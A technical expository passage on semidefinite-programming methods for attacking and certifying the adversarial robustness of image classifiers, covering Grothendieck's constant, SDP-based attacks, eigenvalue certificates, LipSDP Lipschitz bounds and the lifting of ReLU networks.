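Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the sum of absolute output changes, $\|J\delta\|_1$. As in the generalised power method, this is the maximum of $y^\top J\delta$ over two boxes, one for $\delta$ and one for the output weights $y$. The relaxation uses an arrow $u_i$ for each input and an arrow $v_j$ for each output:

$$\max\;\sum_{ji}J_{ji}\langle v_j,u_i\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|u_i\|_2\le1,\ \|v_j\|_2\le1 .$$

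A gap between the SDP value and the true maximum can now occur with two inputs and two outputs. If the outputs are $\delta_1+\delta_2$ and $\delta_1-\delta_2$, one of them is $\pm2$ and the other is 0 at every corner of the box, so the maximum sum of their absolute values is 2. The SDP replaces the inputs with unit vectors. When these vectors are perpendicular, their sum and difference both have length $\sqrt2$, so the SDP value is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$.

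Grothendieck's constant $K_G$ is the smallest factor that bounds this gap for matrices of every size. The argument for $\pi/2$ doesn't apply, because the matrix of a bilinear form is not positive semidefinite, and the difference between the arcsine and its argument may count against the attacker. Jean-Louis Krivine found a way to cancel the arcsine in 1977. Before cutting with a random plane, he replaced the arrows by new ones with

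$$\langle v_j',u_i'\rangle=\sin\big(c\,\langle v_j,u_i\rangle\big),$$

so that the expected product of signs is exactly $\tfrac{2c}\pi\langle v_j,u_i\rangle$. The power series of the sine has terms of both signs, but one can attach the minus signs to the output arrows alone. The new arrows then have squared length $\sinh c$, which equals one at $c=\ln(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.881$. Every entry of $J$ loses the same factor, and therefore $K_G\le\pi/(2c)\approx1.782$. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) describes how later work turned this proof into an efficient rounding method, which guarantees an attack worth at least the SDP value divided by 1.78.

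The exact value of $K_G$ is still unknown. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, place it between $6\pi/11\approx1.7135$ and $1.7818$, using results they found with their own AI research system. The lower bound had been 1.6769 since the work of Davie and Reeds in the 1980s and early 1990s, apart from two tiny improvements earlier in 2026. The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for certificates, because the bound on $\|J\delta\|_1$ is at most 78% too high whatever the true constant.

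### Attacks that may leave the box

Neither guarantee covers the margin of a general quadratic classifier, which may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Without the assumption that $Q$ is positive semidefinite, *Approximate kernel clustering* gives the worst gap as a factor of order $\log n$ for $n$ coordinates. (For this to make sense, the diagonal of $Q$ has to be zero, or the true maximum could be zero or negative.)

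Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, put the loss elsewhere. They require an attack that does at least as much damage as the best one in the box, but let it exceed the box by some factor $\gamma$. Their rounding doesn't take signs. For each coordinate it splits the arrow $u_i$ into its component along $u_0$, the arrow of the constant, and the perpendicular remainder $u_i^\perp$, and sets

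$$\delta_i=\langle u_i,u_0\rangle+\langle u_i^\perp,\zeta\rangle$$

with a Gaussian vector $\zeta$. A short calculation gives $\mathbb E[\delta_i\delta_j]=\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$, so the expected damage equals the SDP value for every quadratic, with or without a linear term. This is the randomising attacker of the previous section, now with an explicit distribution.

The price is size. Each $\delta_i$ has a standard deviation of at most $\varepsilon$, and the largest of $n$ such numbers grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For 784 pixels the largest deviation is typically between three and four times $\varepsilon$. In the two-variable example above, the rounding gives

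$$\delta=\Big(-\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\zeta,\;-\tfrac12-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\zeta\Big),\qquad\text{damage}=4.5+4.5\,\zeta^2 ,$$

where $\zeta$ is a single standard Gaussian number. The damage averages 9 and reaches 9 when $|\zeta|\ge1$, which happens in about 32% of draws. At $\zeta=1$ the perturbation is $(0.37,-1.37)$, so it exceeds the box by 37%.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that a single draw reaches the SDP value with at least constant probability, while staying within $O(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log n})$ in every coordinate. For any quadratic classifier, their algorithm therefore either finds a label-changing perturbation of that size or certifies that no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the label. If the smallest successful attack lies between the two sizes, it may do either.

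The factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ is close to what one can hope for. When the damage is purely quadratic, multiplying $\delta$ by $\gamma$ multiplies the damage by $\gamma^2$, so a gap of $\log n$ in damage corresponds to one of $\sqrt{\log n}$ in size. Approximating such quadratics to within some fixed power of $\log n$ is already intractable under standard assumptions. (By the same scaling, the positive semidefinite case needs a box only $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times as large.)

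The attack also yields a training algorithm. A polynomial's value is linear in its coefficients, so the coefficients that withstand every allowed perturbation of the training examples form a convex set. The ellipsoid method can find a point in a convex set if it has a way to find violated constraints, and each successful attack on the current classifier provides one. If some quadratic classifier withstands all perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds one that withstands size $\varepsilon/O(\sqrt{\log n})$ on nearly all inputs. For linear classifiers, it achieves the full $\varepsilon$. Awasthi and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable for quadratics. Unless NP = RP (another unlikely collapse of complexity classes), no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a classifier that withstands the full $\varepsilon$, even if the classifier may err on any fixed share of inputs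 below a quarter.

### An SDP attack on a ReLU network

The same paper attacks networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$, the margin is a linear function plus some absolute values of linear functions and minus others. Awasthi and colleagues write each absolute value with a plus sign as a maximum, $|a|=\max_{|y|\le1}ya$, which produces bilinear terms in $y$ and $\delta$. The absolute values with a minus sign give concave terms, so linear constraints are enough for them. When rounding the solution, they enlarge the random part of $\delta$ and shrink that of $y$ by the same factor, which leaves the expected products of $y$ and $\delta$ unchanged and keeps the $y$'s within their limits. The method has a guarantee like the one for quadratics only under conditions on the SDP solution itself.

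The method was tested on MNIST networks with 1,024 hidden units and compared with PGD. The network used for the larger perturbation budget had been trained adversarially.

| Budget per pixel | SDP attack succeeds where PGD succeeded | SDP attack succeeds where PGD failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 297 of 300 | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | 138 of 138 | 45 of 100 |

The 800 failures in the first row come from random samples, so PGD missed a working perturbation on roughly 30% of the images where it failed. The 100 in the second row are the images whose two highest scores were closest, so 45% is surely too high for PGD's failures as a whole. Both rows may understate how often the SDP attack can succeed, because it tried only the runner-up class.

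The comparison does not give the two methods equal computing time. Each SDP took an average of 200 seconds on a desktop computer, and a longer PGD search with more starting points might have found some of the missing attacks. To keep the rounded perturbations inside the box, Awasthi and colleagues solved the SDP with only 7% of the true budget in the first row and 20% in the second. The SDP values from these runs therefore do not certify anything at the full budget.

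### Certified robustness from low-rank data

A Euclidean certificate also gives a certificate for a box. Suppose a classifier's answer at $x$ cannot change within Euclidean distance $r$. If each coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the corners of the box are $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from $x$, so the answer cannot change within the box if $\varepsilon\le r/\sqrt n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $n=3{,}072$ and $\sqrt n\approx55.4$, so a Euclidean radius of 1 gives a limit of about 0.018 per coordinate.

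Awasthi, Jain and colleagues reduce this loss by projecting the input onto a subspace before classifying it, in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020). A box perturbation moves the projected input by at most $\varepsilon\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}$, where $\Pi$ is the projection, and this norm replaces $\sqrt n$. For a subspace of dimension $k$, the norm lies between $\sqrt k$ and $\sqrt n$. By duality, it equals the largest sum of absolute entries of any unit vector in the subspace, so the subspace should contain only vectors with a few large entries. They look for such a subspace with sparse principal component analysis, which finds directions that explain most of the data and have few non-zero entries.

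A certificate needs an upper bound on the norm, and $\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}^2$ is the maximum of $\delta^\top\Pi\delta$ over the box. The SDP bounds this maximum to within a factor of $\pi/2$, but standard solvers are slow even for one colour channel, where $X$ has 1,024 rows. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues therefore replace the solver with a sequence of eigenvalue problems. Each coordinate gets a positive weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to $n$. The ellipsoid $\sum_i\alpha_i\delta_i^2\le n$ contains the whole box, and maximising $\delta^\top\Pi\delta$ over it requires computing only one top eigenvector. If the maximising vector exceeds a coordinate's limit, the algorithm raises that coordinate's weight and solves again. For $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, equal weights give the bound 8, and the weights $(1.6,\,0.4)$ give the exact value 5. Every round produces a valid bound, so the algorithm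 can stop at any time. Getting within a factor $1+\eta$ of the SDP value takes on the order of $n\log n/\eta^3$ rounds.

The experiments kept 200 dimensions for each colour channel of the CIFAR images, or 600 in total. The algorithm certified a norm of 30.22 for CIFAR-10 and 29.97 for CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), compared with 55.42 when all dimensions are kept. The same Euclidean certificate therefore covers a box about 1.8 times as wide. For any 600-dimensional subspace, the norm is at least $\sqrt{600}\approx24.5$.

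The Euclidean certificates come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. They hold with high probability, and the certified radius grows with the margin of the vote and the strength of the noise. Projection also helps here, because noise outside the subspace never reaches the classifier, so one can use stronger noise inside it. On CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of at least 35% at a Euclidean radius of 1, projection raised accuracy on clean images from about 50% to about 65%. At very small radii, the older method without projection was better.

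These experiments use the discrete cosine transform to write each image as a sum of waves, and the box limits the wave coefficients rather than the pixels. This choice matters a great deal because a uniformly grey image has only one non-zero wave coefficient, but in pixels its unit vector has $n$ equal entries of $1/\sqrt n$, which add up to $\sqrt n$. So if the subspace contains uniform changes in brightness, as one would expect for photographs, an attacker with a limit on each pixel can shift all the pixels together, and the projection does not improve the conversion.

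## How can an eigenvalue bound certify a two-layer network?

Raghunathan and colleagues' 2018 certificate bounds how steep the margin can be in a network with one hidden layer. The maximum of a bilinear form over two boxes gives such a bound, and evaluating the dual of its SDP relaxation requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

Let $f(x)=v^\top\sigma(Wx)$ be the margin of a wrong class, where $W$ holds the weights from the $d$ inputs to the $m$ hidden units, $\sigma$ is the activation function, applied to each unit, and $v$ is the wrong class's output weights minus the correct class's. The argument works for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU.

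### From the margin to a bilinear problem

The one-step attack's estimate, $f(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, is not an upper bound on the worst margin in the box. Raghunathan and colleagues note that defences which penalise the gradient only at the training points tend to produce networks with sharp curvature just beyond those points. They therefore follow the gradient along the whole segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$:

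$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\int_0^1\nabla f(x+\tau\delta)^\top\delta\,d\tau\;\le\;f(x)+\varepsilon\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\tilde x$ ranges over the box around $x$.

By the chain rule, $\nabla f(\tilde x)=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,\sigma'(W\tilde x)$, so $\tilde x$ matters only through the slopes of the hidden units. The next step ignores which slopes can occur together and lets the attacker choose any vector $s$ of slopes in $[0,1]^m$. Writing the 1-norm as a maximum over signs $t$ then gives

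$$\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_1\;\le\;\max_{s\in[0,1]^m}\|W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s\|_1=\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

Treating the slopes as free variables can make the bound arbitrarily loose. Two hidden units with the same input weights and bias, and with output weights $1$ and $-1$, cancel at every input, but $s=(1,0)$ turns on only one of them. The bound also ignores the hidden units' biases, because they affect only where each slope occurs.

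### The lifted matrix

To get variables between $-1$ and $1$ throughout, we replace $s$ by $\tfrac12(\mathbf 1+s)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac12\,t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)(\mathbf 1+s)=\tfrac12\,t^\top W^\top v+\tfrac12\,t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

The first term multiplies $t$ by a constant and the second multiplies $t$ by $s$. With $y=(1,t,s)$, a vector of $D=d+m+1$ entries, the objective equals $\tfrac14y^\top My$ for

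$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&v^\top W&0\\W^\top v&0&W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\0&\mathrm{diag}(v)\,W&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor is $\tfrac14$ because a symmetric matrix contains every product twice.

The 2018 paper's printed version of $M$ incorrectly couples the constant to $s$ instead of $t$. For a single hidden unit, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ raises $f$ from 0 to 2. The matrix above gives a bound of 2, but the printed one gives 1, which is smaller than the actual increase. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) restates the program with the constant in the right place, so the error is probably typographical.

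Lifting $yy^\top$ to a matrix $P$ and dropping the rank condition gives the certificate:

$$f(x+\delta)\;\le\;f(x)+\frac\varepsilon4\max_{P\succeq0,\;P_{ii}\le1}\langle M,P\rangle .$$

Since the problem is bilinear, the SDP's value is at most Grothendieck's constant times the maximum it relaxes. Neither $x$ nor $\varepsilon$ appears inside the maximum, so one SDP per pair of classes works for every input and every budget. Ten classes require 45 SDPs, because swapping the two classes in a pair only changes the sign of $v$, and flipping the sign of $t$ undoes this. In 2018 each SDP took about ten minutes, so a whole network took roughly eight hours. After that, certifying an image only requires computing its scores and checking that the upper bounds for all nine wrong classes are negative.

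### The dual certificate

For any vector $c$ with $D$ entries, and any $P$ that the SDP allows,

$$\langle M,P\rangle=\langle M-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}\;\le\;D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}^+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The first term on the right is the eigenvalue bound for the ball, applied to a matrix $P$ whose trace is at most $D$. The second term uses only $0\le P_{ii}\le1$.

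The derivation holds for any $c$, so a badly chosen $c$ gives a certificate that is loose but still valid. The certificate can therefore be trusted even if the problem hasn't been solved to optimality. By semidefinite duality, the best $c$ attains the SDP value exactly.

The factor $D$ makes the bound sensitive to small positive eigenvalues. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) points out that any positive eigenvalue causes a large spike in such objectives. With 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, $D=1{,}285$, so an eigenvalue of 0.01 adds about $3.2\varepsilon$ to the bound on the margin.

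### A network with two hidden units

Consider the network

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad f(x)=z_1+z_2,$$

at the input $x=(0,0)$ with $\varepsilon=1$. Since $f(0,0)=0$, each bound on the change is also a bound on the output. The largest output in the box is 2, for example at $(1,0)$. Here $v=(1,1)$, and the bilinear objective is

$$\tfrac12\big[t_1(2+s_1+s_2)+t_2(s_1-s_2)\big].$$

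As in the earlier bilinear example, $|s_1+s_2|+|s_1-s_2|=2$ whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each $\pm 1$, so the maximum is 2. Using the gradient bound and freeing the slopes introduce no error here.

The SDP can again use perpendicular unit vectors for $s_1$ and $s_2$, whose sum and difference each have length $\sqrt2$. If the vectors for the constant and $t_1$ point along the sum, and the vector for $t_2$ points along the difference, the value is $\tfrac12(2+\sqrt2+\sqrt2)=1+\sqrt2$.

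To prove that the SDP can do no better, order the coordinates as the constant, $t_1,t_2,s_1,s_2$ and take $c=(2,\,2+\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2,\,\sqrt2)$. Then $y^\top(M-\mathrm{diag}(c))\,y$, with $y_0$ for the constant's entry, equals

$$-2(y_0-t_1)^2-\sqrt2\Big(s_1-\frac{t_1+t_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\sqrt2\Big(s_2-\frac{t_1-t_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 .$$

This is never positive, so the eigenvalue term is zero. The entries of $c$ sum to $4+4\sqrt2$, and a quarter of that is $1+\sqrt2$.

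| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest output in the box | 2 |
| $\varepsilon$ times the largest gradient norm | 2 |
| SDP, or dual with the best $c$ | $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$ |
| Dual with $c=(2,\,3.4,\,1.4,\,1.4,\,1.4)$ | 2.418 |
| Spectral bound | $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ |
| Dual with $c=0$ | 3.06 |

The spectral bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|W\|\,\|v\|_2$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm and the factor $\sqrt d$ comes from replacing the box with the Euclidean ball that encloses it. Rounding the best $c$ to one decimal barely weakens the eigenvalue certificate. With $c=0$, the certificate is still valid but looser than the spectral bound.

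### Training with a top eigenvector

Minimising the SDP value during training would require solving an SDP for every pair of classes at every step. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this by using the dual, which lets them minimise over $c$ and the weights together. For each pair of classes, they add the right-hand side of the dual inequality, with its own $c$, to the classification loss, and they run ordinary gradient descent on the total.

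Nearly all the computation in the gradient goes into finding a top eigenvector. If $u$ is a unit top eigenvector of $M-\mathrm{diag}(c)$ and its eigenvalue is positive, then a small change $\Delta$ in $M$ changes the eigenvalue by $u^\top\Delta u$. The derivative of the bound with respect to a positive $c_i$ is $1-Du_i^2$, so gradient descent raises $c_i$ when $u_i^2$ is greater than $1/D$, an equal share of the eigenvector's squared length. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues reweight coordinates in a similar way when they bound a projection.

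The Lanczos algorithm, a faster relative of the power method, finds $u$ by multiplying the matrix by vectors. To save time, each training step picks one class at random and updates only its nine pairs. Lanczos occasionally failed because the two largest eigenvalues were too close together, and the program then computed a full singular value decomposition instead. Such near-ties are expected. If the top eigenvalue at the best $c$ is unique, the SDP has a rank-one solution and is exact, so good training pushes the top eigenvalues together wherever the relaxation is not exact. In the two-unit example, the top eigenvalue at the best $c$ is zero and has two independent eigenvectors.

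Each training step also produces a valid certificate for the current weights. On MNIST, these certificates were almost as good as the bounds from solving the SDPs fully. Giving more weight in the penalty to pairs of classes that often had the largest bound improved the certificates further.

### The MNIST results of 2018

The network with the 35% guarantee had 500 hidden units and misclassified 4.2% of clean test images. Raghunathan and colleagues compared it with a network of the same size trained by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong to minimise a bound from an LP relaxation, and applied both bounds to both networks at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

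| Trained to minimise | Error found by PGD | SDP certificate | LP certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

A certified error bound of 93% or 99% is almost uninformative, since PGD found errors on far fewer images. Each training method evidently produces weights for which its own relaxation is fairly tight and the other is loose. The SDP certificate was also loose for an adversarially trained network of the same size, whose PGD error was only 11%, though it was always tighter than the spectral bound and the corresponding Frobenius norm bound. The 2018 method could therefore produce a network with a meaningful guarantee, but it could not certify a network trained for robustness in another way.

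The SDP bound worked much better as a training penalty than the simpler spectral and Frobenius norms. Networks trained with either norm had more than 35% error under PGD alone, while the SDP-trained network was certified to have at most 35% error under any attack.

Raghunathan and colleagues also compared their result with that of a larger, deeper network that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. That network's worst observed error was 11% at the much larger budget of 0.3. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to depth, because their SDP-trained network's PGD error was close to that of the adversarially trained network of the same size. This supports the claim that training on the certificate sacrifices little robustness against PGD, but it doesn't explain the gap between 15% and 35%. The LP method already worked for deeper networks, and Kolter and Wong used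 it to train a four-layer convolutional network with a certified error of 5.7%.

### A global Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. The certificate contains one. With $L=\tfrac14\max\langle M,P\rangle$,

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\;\le\;L\,\|\delta\|_\infty\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ and }\delta .$$

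*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) classifies the 2018 method as a Lipschitz estimate in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for networks with one hidden layer. A Lipschitz bound holds at every input, so it only has to be computed once, but it can be loose at a particular input. In the two-unit network at $x=(-3,0)$, both units stay inactive throughout the box with $\varepsilon=1$, so the output is constant, yet the certificate's bound on the change in output is 2.41.

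Wang and colleagues study the largest gradient norm over all choices of the slopes $s$, which they call the formal global Lipschitz constant. They prove that approximating it to arbitrary accuracy is hard for the box, but that the SDP approximates it to within a factor of Grothendieck's constant. For the true Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, they cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. The results differ because the formal constant lets the slopes vary freely. When units cancel, this can make the gap between the two constants arbitrarily large.

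Wang and colleagues computed the bounds for MNIST networks trained in the ordinary way, using the score for the digit 8. They compared the SDP with LiPopt, a method based on linear programming, and with the product of the layers' norms. The largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Steepest sampled gradient | SDP bound | LiPopt | Product of norms |
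|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 175 | 185 | 259 | 579 |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 307 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| Seven hidden layers of 64 units | 1,131 | 8,327 | not feasible | 82 million |

For the smallest network, searching through all activation patterns gave the same 175.24 as sampling, so 175.24 is the true constant and the SDP bound is less than 6% too high. Even an accurate bound may be too large to certify anything. A constant of 425 allows the score to change by up to 42.5 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, probably far more than the gap between the top two classes. The bound for seven hidden layers comes from an extension of the dual program, which has no guarantee like the one for a single hidden layer. The computations took 22 to 330 seconds per class, counting only the faster program where two equivalent ones applied.

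### LipSDP for Euclidean perturbations

LipSDP, the best-known SDP for Lipschitz constants, replaces each activation function with a quadratic inequality. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues designed it for the ball in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

Take two inputs that differ by $\delta$. Let $a=W\delta$ be the change in what enters the hidden units and $b$ the change in what leaves them. (Any biases cancel.) If the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, then $b_i$ lies between 0 and $a_i$, which is equivalent to

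$$b_i(a_i-b_i)\ge0 .$$

Now suppose that some $\rho$ and some multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ satisfy

$$(v^\top b)^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,b_i(a_i-b_i)\;\le\;\rho\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

for all vectors $\delta$ and $b$, including those that no activation function could produce. For the changes that can occur, the sum is non-negative. The output therefore changes by at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|\delta\|_2$. With $T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, the condition is

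$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I&W^\top T\\TW&vv^\top-2T\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 ,$$

which is linear in $\rho$ and $\lambda$, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is an SDP. This is the kind of certificate that the S-lemma supplies, but with one multiplier for each hidden unit. With several constraints, some true bounds may have no such certificate.

The multipliers help when the layers stretch different directions. For

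$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

the product of the layers' spectral norms is about 100.5. With $\lambda=(2,200)$ and $\rho=200$, maximising over $\delta$ reduces the condition to $(b_1+10b_2)^2\le2b_1^2+200b_2^2$, which always holds. The resulting bound, $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$, is exact, because the gradient is $(10,10)$ wherever both units are active.

For networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues show that LipSDP is the dual of the lifted problem for the largest Euclidean gradient norm over free slopes. By the $\pi/2$ theorem, LipSDP overestimates that norm by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. On the two-unit network it gives exactly 2, the true Euclidean constant. Converting this constant to the box multiplies it by $\sqrt2$, so although it is exact for the Euclidean norm, it gives a poor bound of 2.83 for the box, no better than the spectral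 bound.

If $L$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, Fazlyab and colleagues certify an input up to Euclidean distance $g/(\sqrt2L)$, where $g$ is the gap between its two highest scores. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because one score can rise while the other falls.

### An invalid variant

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. The one that needs the least computation uses one multiplier per layer, and the middle one uses one per unit, as above. The third, intended to be the most accurate, adds a multiplier for every pair of units, on the grounds that all units apply the same function $\varphi$. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this last version is invalid.

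When two units' inputs change by $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their outputs change by $b_1$ and $b_2$, the pairwise inequalities require $b_1-b_2$ to lie between 0 and $a_1-a_2$. This can fail if the units start from different inputs. For example, if one ReLU unit's input rises from $-1.5$ to $0$ and another's rises from $0$ to $1$, then $a_1-a_2=0.5$ but $b_1-b_2=-1$.

The consequences can be severe. Pauli and colleagues built a network with one input and two tanh units that closely follows a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both units have the same input weight, so $a_1-a_2$ is always zero, and the faulty program accepts any positive number as a bound. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that this version's bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all weight matrices. In hindsight, that closeness is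 no evidence of accuracy. (The simple lower bound isn't always valid either: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has slope 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.)

The version with one multiplier per unit remains valid, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts $T$ to diagonal matrices. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites the original lemma for the set of multipliers, so anyone implementing LipSDP from that description should use diagonal multipliers instead.

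Pauli and colleagues also train with the valid version. With $T$ fixed, a rearranged form of the matrix inequality is linear in the weights, so they alternate between ordinary training steps and an SDP that adjusts a copy of the weights to satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound. The copy satisfies the bound throughout training, but each round requires solving a full SDP, whereas the 2018 method needed only eigenvectors.

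### Deeper networks and smaller regions

On a nine-core computer in 2019, the valid version of LipSDP with one multiplier per unit took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 units, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' Lipschitz constants. Multiplying them brings back some of the looseness of the product-of-norms bound.

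*ECLipsE* (2024) avoids the multiplication. In the LipSDP matrix for a deep network, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the algorithm can test the matrix inequality by eliminating one layer at a time. At each step, it chooses the current layer's multipliers so that the remaining matrix dominates the largest possible multiple of $W^\top W$, where $W$ holds the next layer's weights. Elimination is exact, but fixing the multipliers layer by layer may give a looser bound than optimising them all together. Computation grows linearly with depth, and according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), memory use doesn't grow with depth.

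*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends this to bounds that hold only within a ball around a given input. The method first bounds each hidden unit's input over the ball, which narrows the range of slopes for that unit. For the two-unit network and the ball of radius 1 around $(-3,0)$, both slopes are 0, so the local bound is also 0. In the paper's experiments, the local bounds were significantly tighter than global ones, and for very small balls they approached the spectral norm of the Jacobian at the centre. A faster variant replaces every SDP with an explicit formula.

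Another approach, by Wang and others in 2024, turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue optimisation problem without splitting it up, and computes the gradients by automatic differentiation. Xu and Sivaranjani list this work among the main ways of scaling LipSDP. It uses the same underlying idea as the 2018 dual.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls semidefinite programming (SDP) a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz constants, but it is efficient only compared with exact methods, which take exponential time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that SDP methods generally scale much less well than the product of norms. Width is harder to handle than depth, because splitting a network by layers doesn't make the layers narrower, and the small SDPs in *ECLipsE* grow with the weight matrices of consecutive layers.

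## How are ReLU networks lifted?

A ReLU unit that receives $a$ and outputs $z=\max(a,0)$ satisfies three conditions that contain no maximum:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge a,\qquad z(z-a)=0 .$$

The ReLU $z = \max(0, a)$ is equivalent to the conditions $z(z - a) = 0$, $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge a$. The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $a$, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Since the conditions contain only linear terms and products of two variables, lifting makes all of them linear. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used this to build an SDP for ReLU networks of any depth.

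For one hidden layer, we lift the vector $(1,x,z)$, where $x$ is the perturbed input and $z$ lists the outputs of the hidden units. Let $P$ stand for the matrix of all products, with blocks $P_x$ (the entries for $1\cdot x$), $P_z$, $P_{xx}$, $P_{xz}$ and $P_{zz}$. With $c$ for the output weights of the wrong class minus those of the correct class, the SDP is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_P\;\;&c^\top P_z\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&P_z\ge0,\quad P_z\ge WP_x,\quad \mathrm{diag}(P_{zz})=\mathrm{diag}(WP_{xz}),\\ &\mathrm{diag}(P_{xx})\le(l+u)\odot P_x-l\odot u,\\ &P_{11}=1,\quad P\succeq0 .\end{aligned}$$

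Here $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper bounds on the input coordinates, and $\odot$ is the entrywise product. The constraint containing $l$ and $u$ is the expanded form of $(x_j-l_j)(x_j-u_j)\le0$. Biases add only linear terms, as in the version in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025).

The previous section's gradient certificate bounds the slope over all inputs at once. This SDP describes the activations near one input, so each combination of image and wrong class needs its own SDP.

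### Vectors on spheres

As in the box problem, the entries of $P$ are inner products of vectors. The constant 1 is represented by a unit vector $e$, each input by a vector $x_j$, and each hidden unit by a vector $z_i$. The value of a variable is the component of its vector along $e$.

Consider one unit, and let $a$ now be the vector of its total input. The equation $z(z-a)=0$ becomes $\langle z,z-a\rangle=0$, so $z$ is perpendicular to $z-a$. By Thales' theorem, $z$ then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $a$. The sphere has centre $a/2$ and radius $\|a\|/2$, so its highest point in the direction of $e$ gives

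$$\langle z,e\rangle\le\tfrac12\big(\langle a,e\rangle+\|a\|\big).$$

If $a$ is a multiple of $e$, the right-hand side is exactly the ReLU of $a$'s value. The longer $a$ is for a given value, the looser the bound. The limits on the inputs therefore matter, because they keep the vectors short by confining each $x_j$ to a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l_j+u_j)e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u_j-l_j)$.

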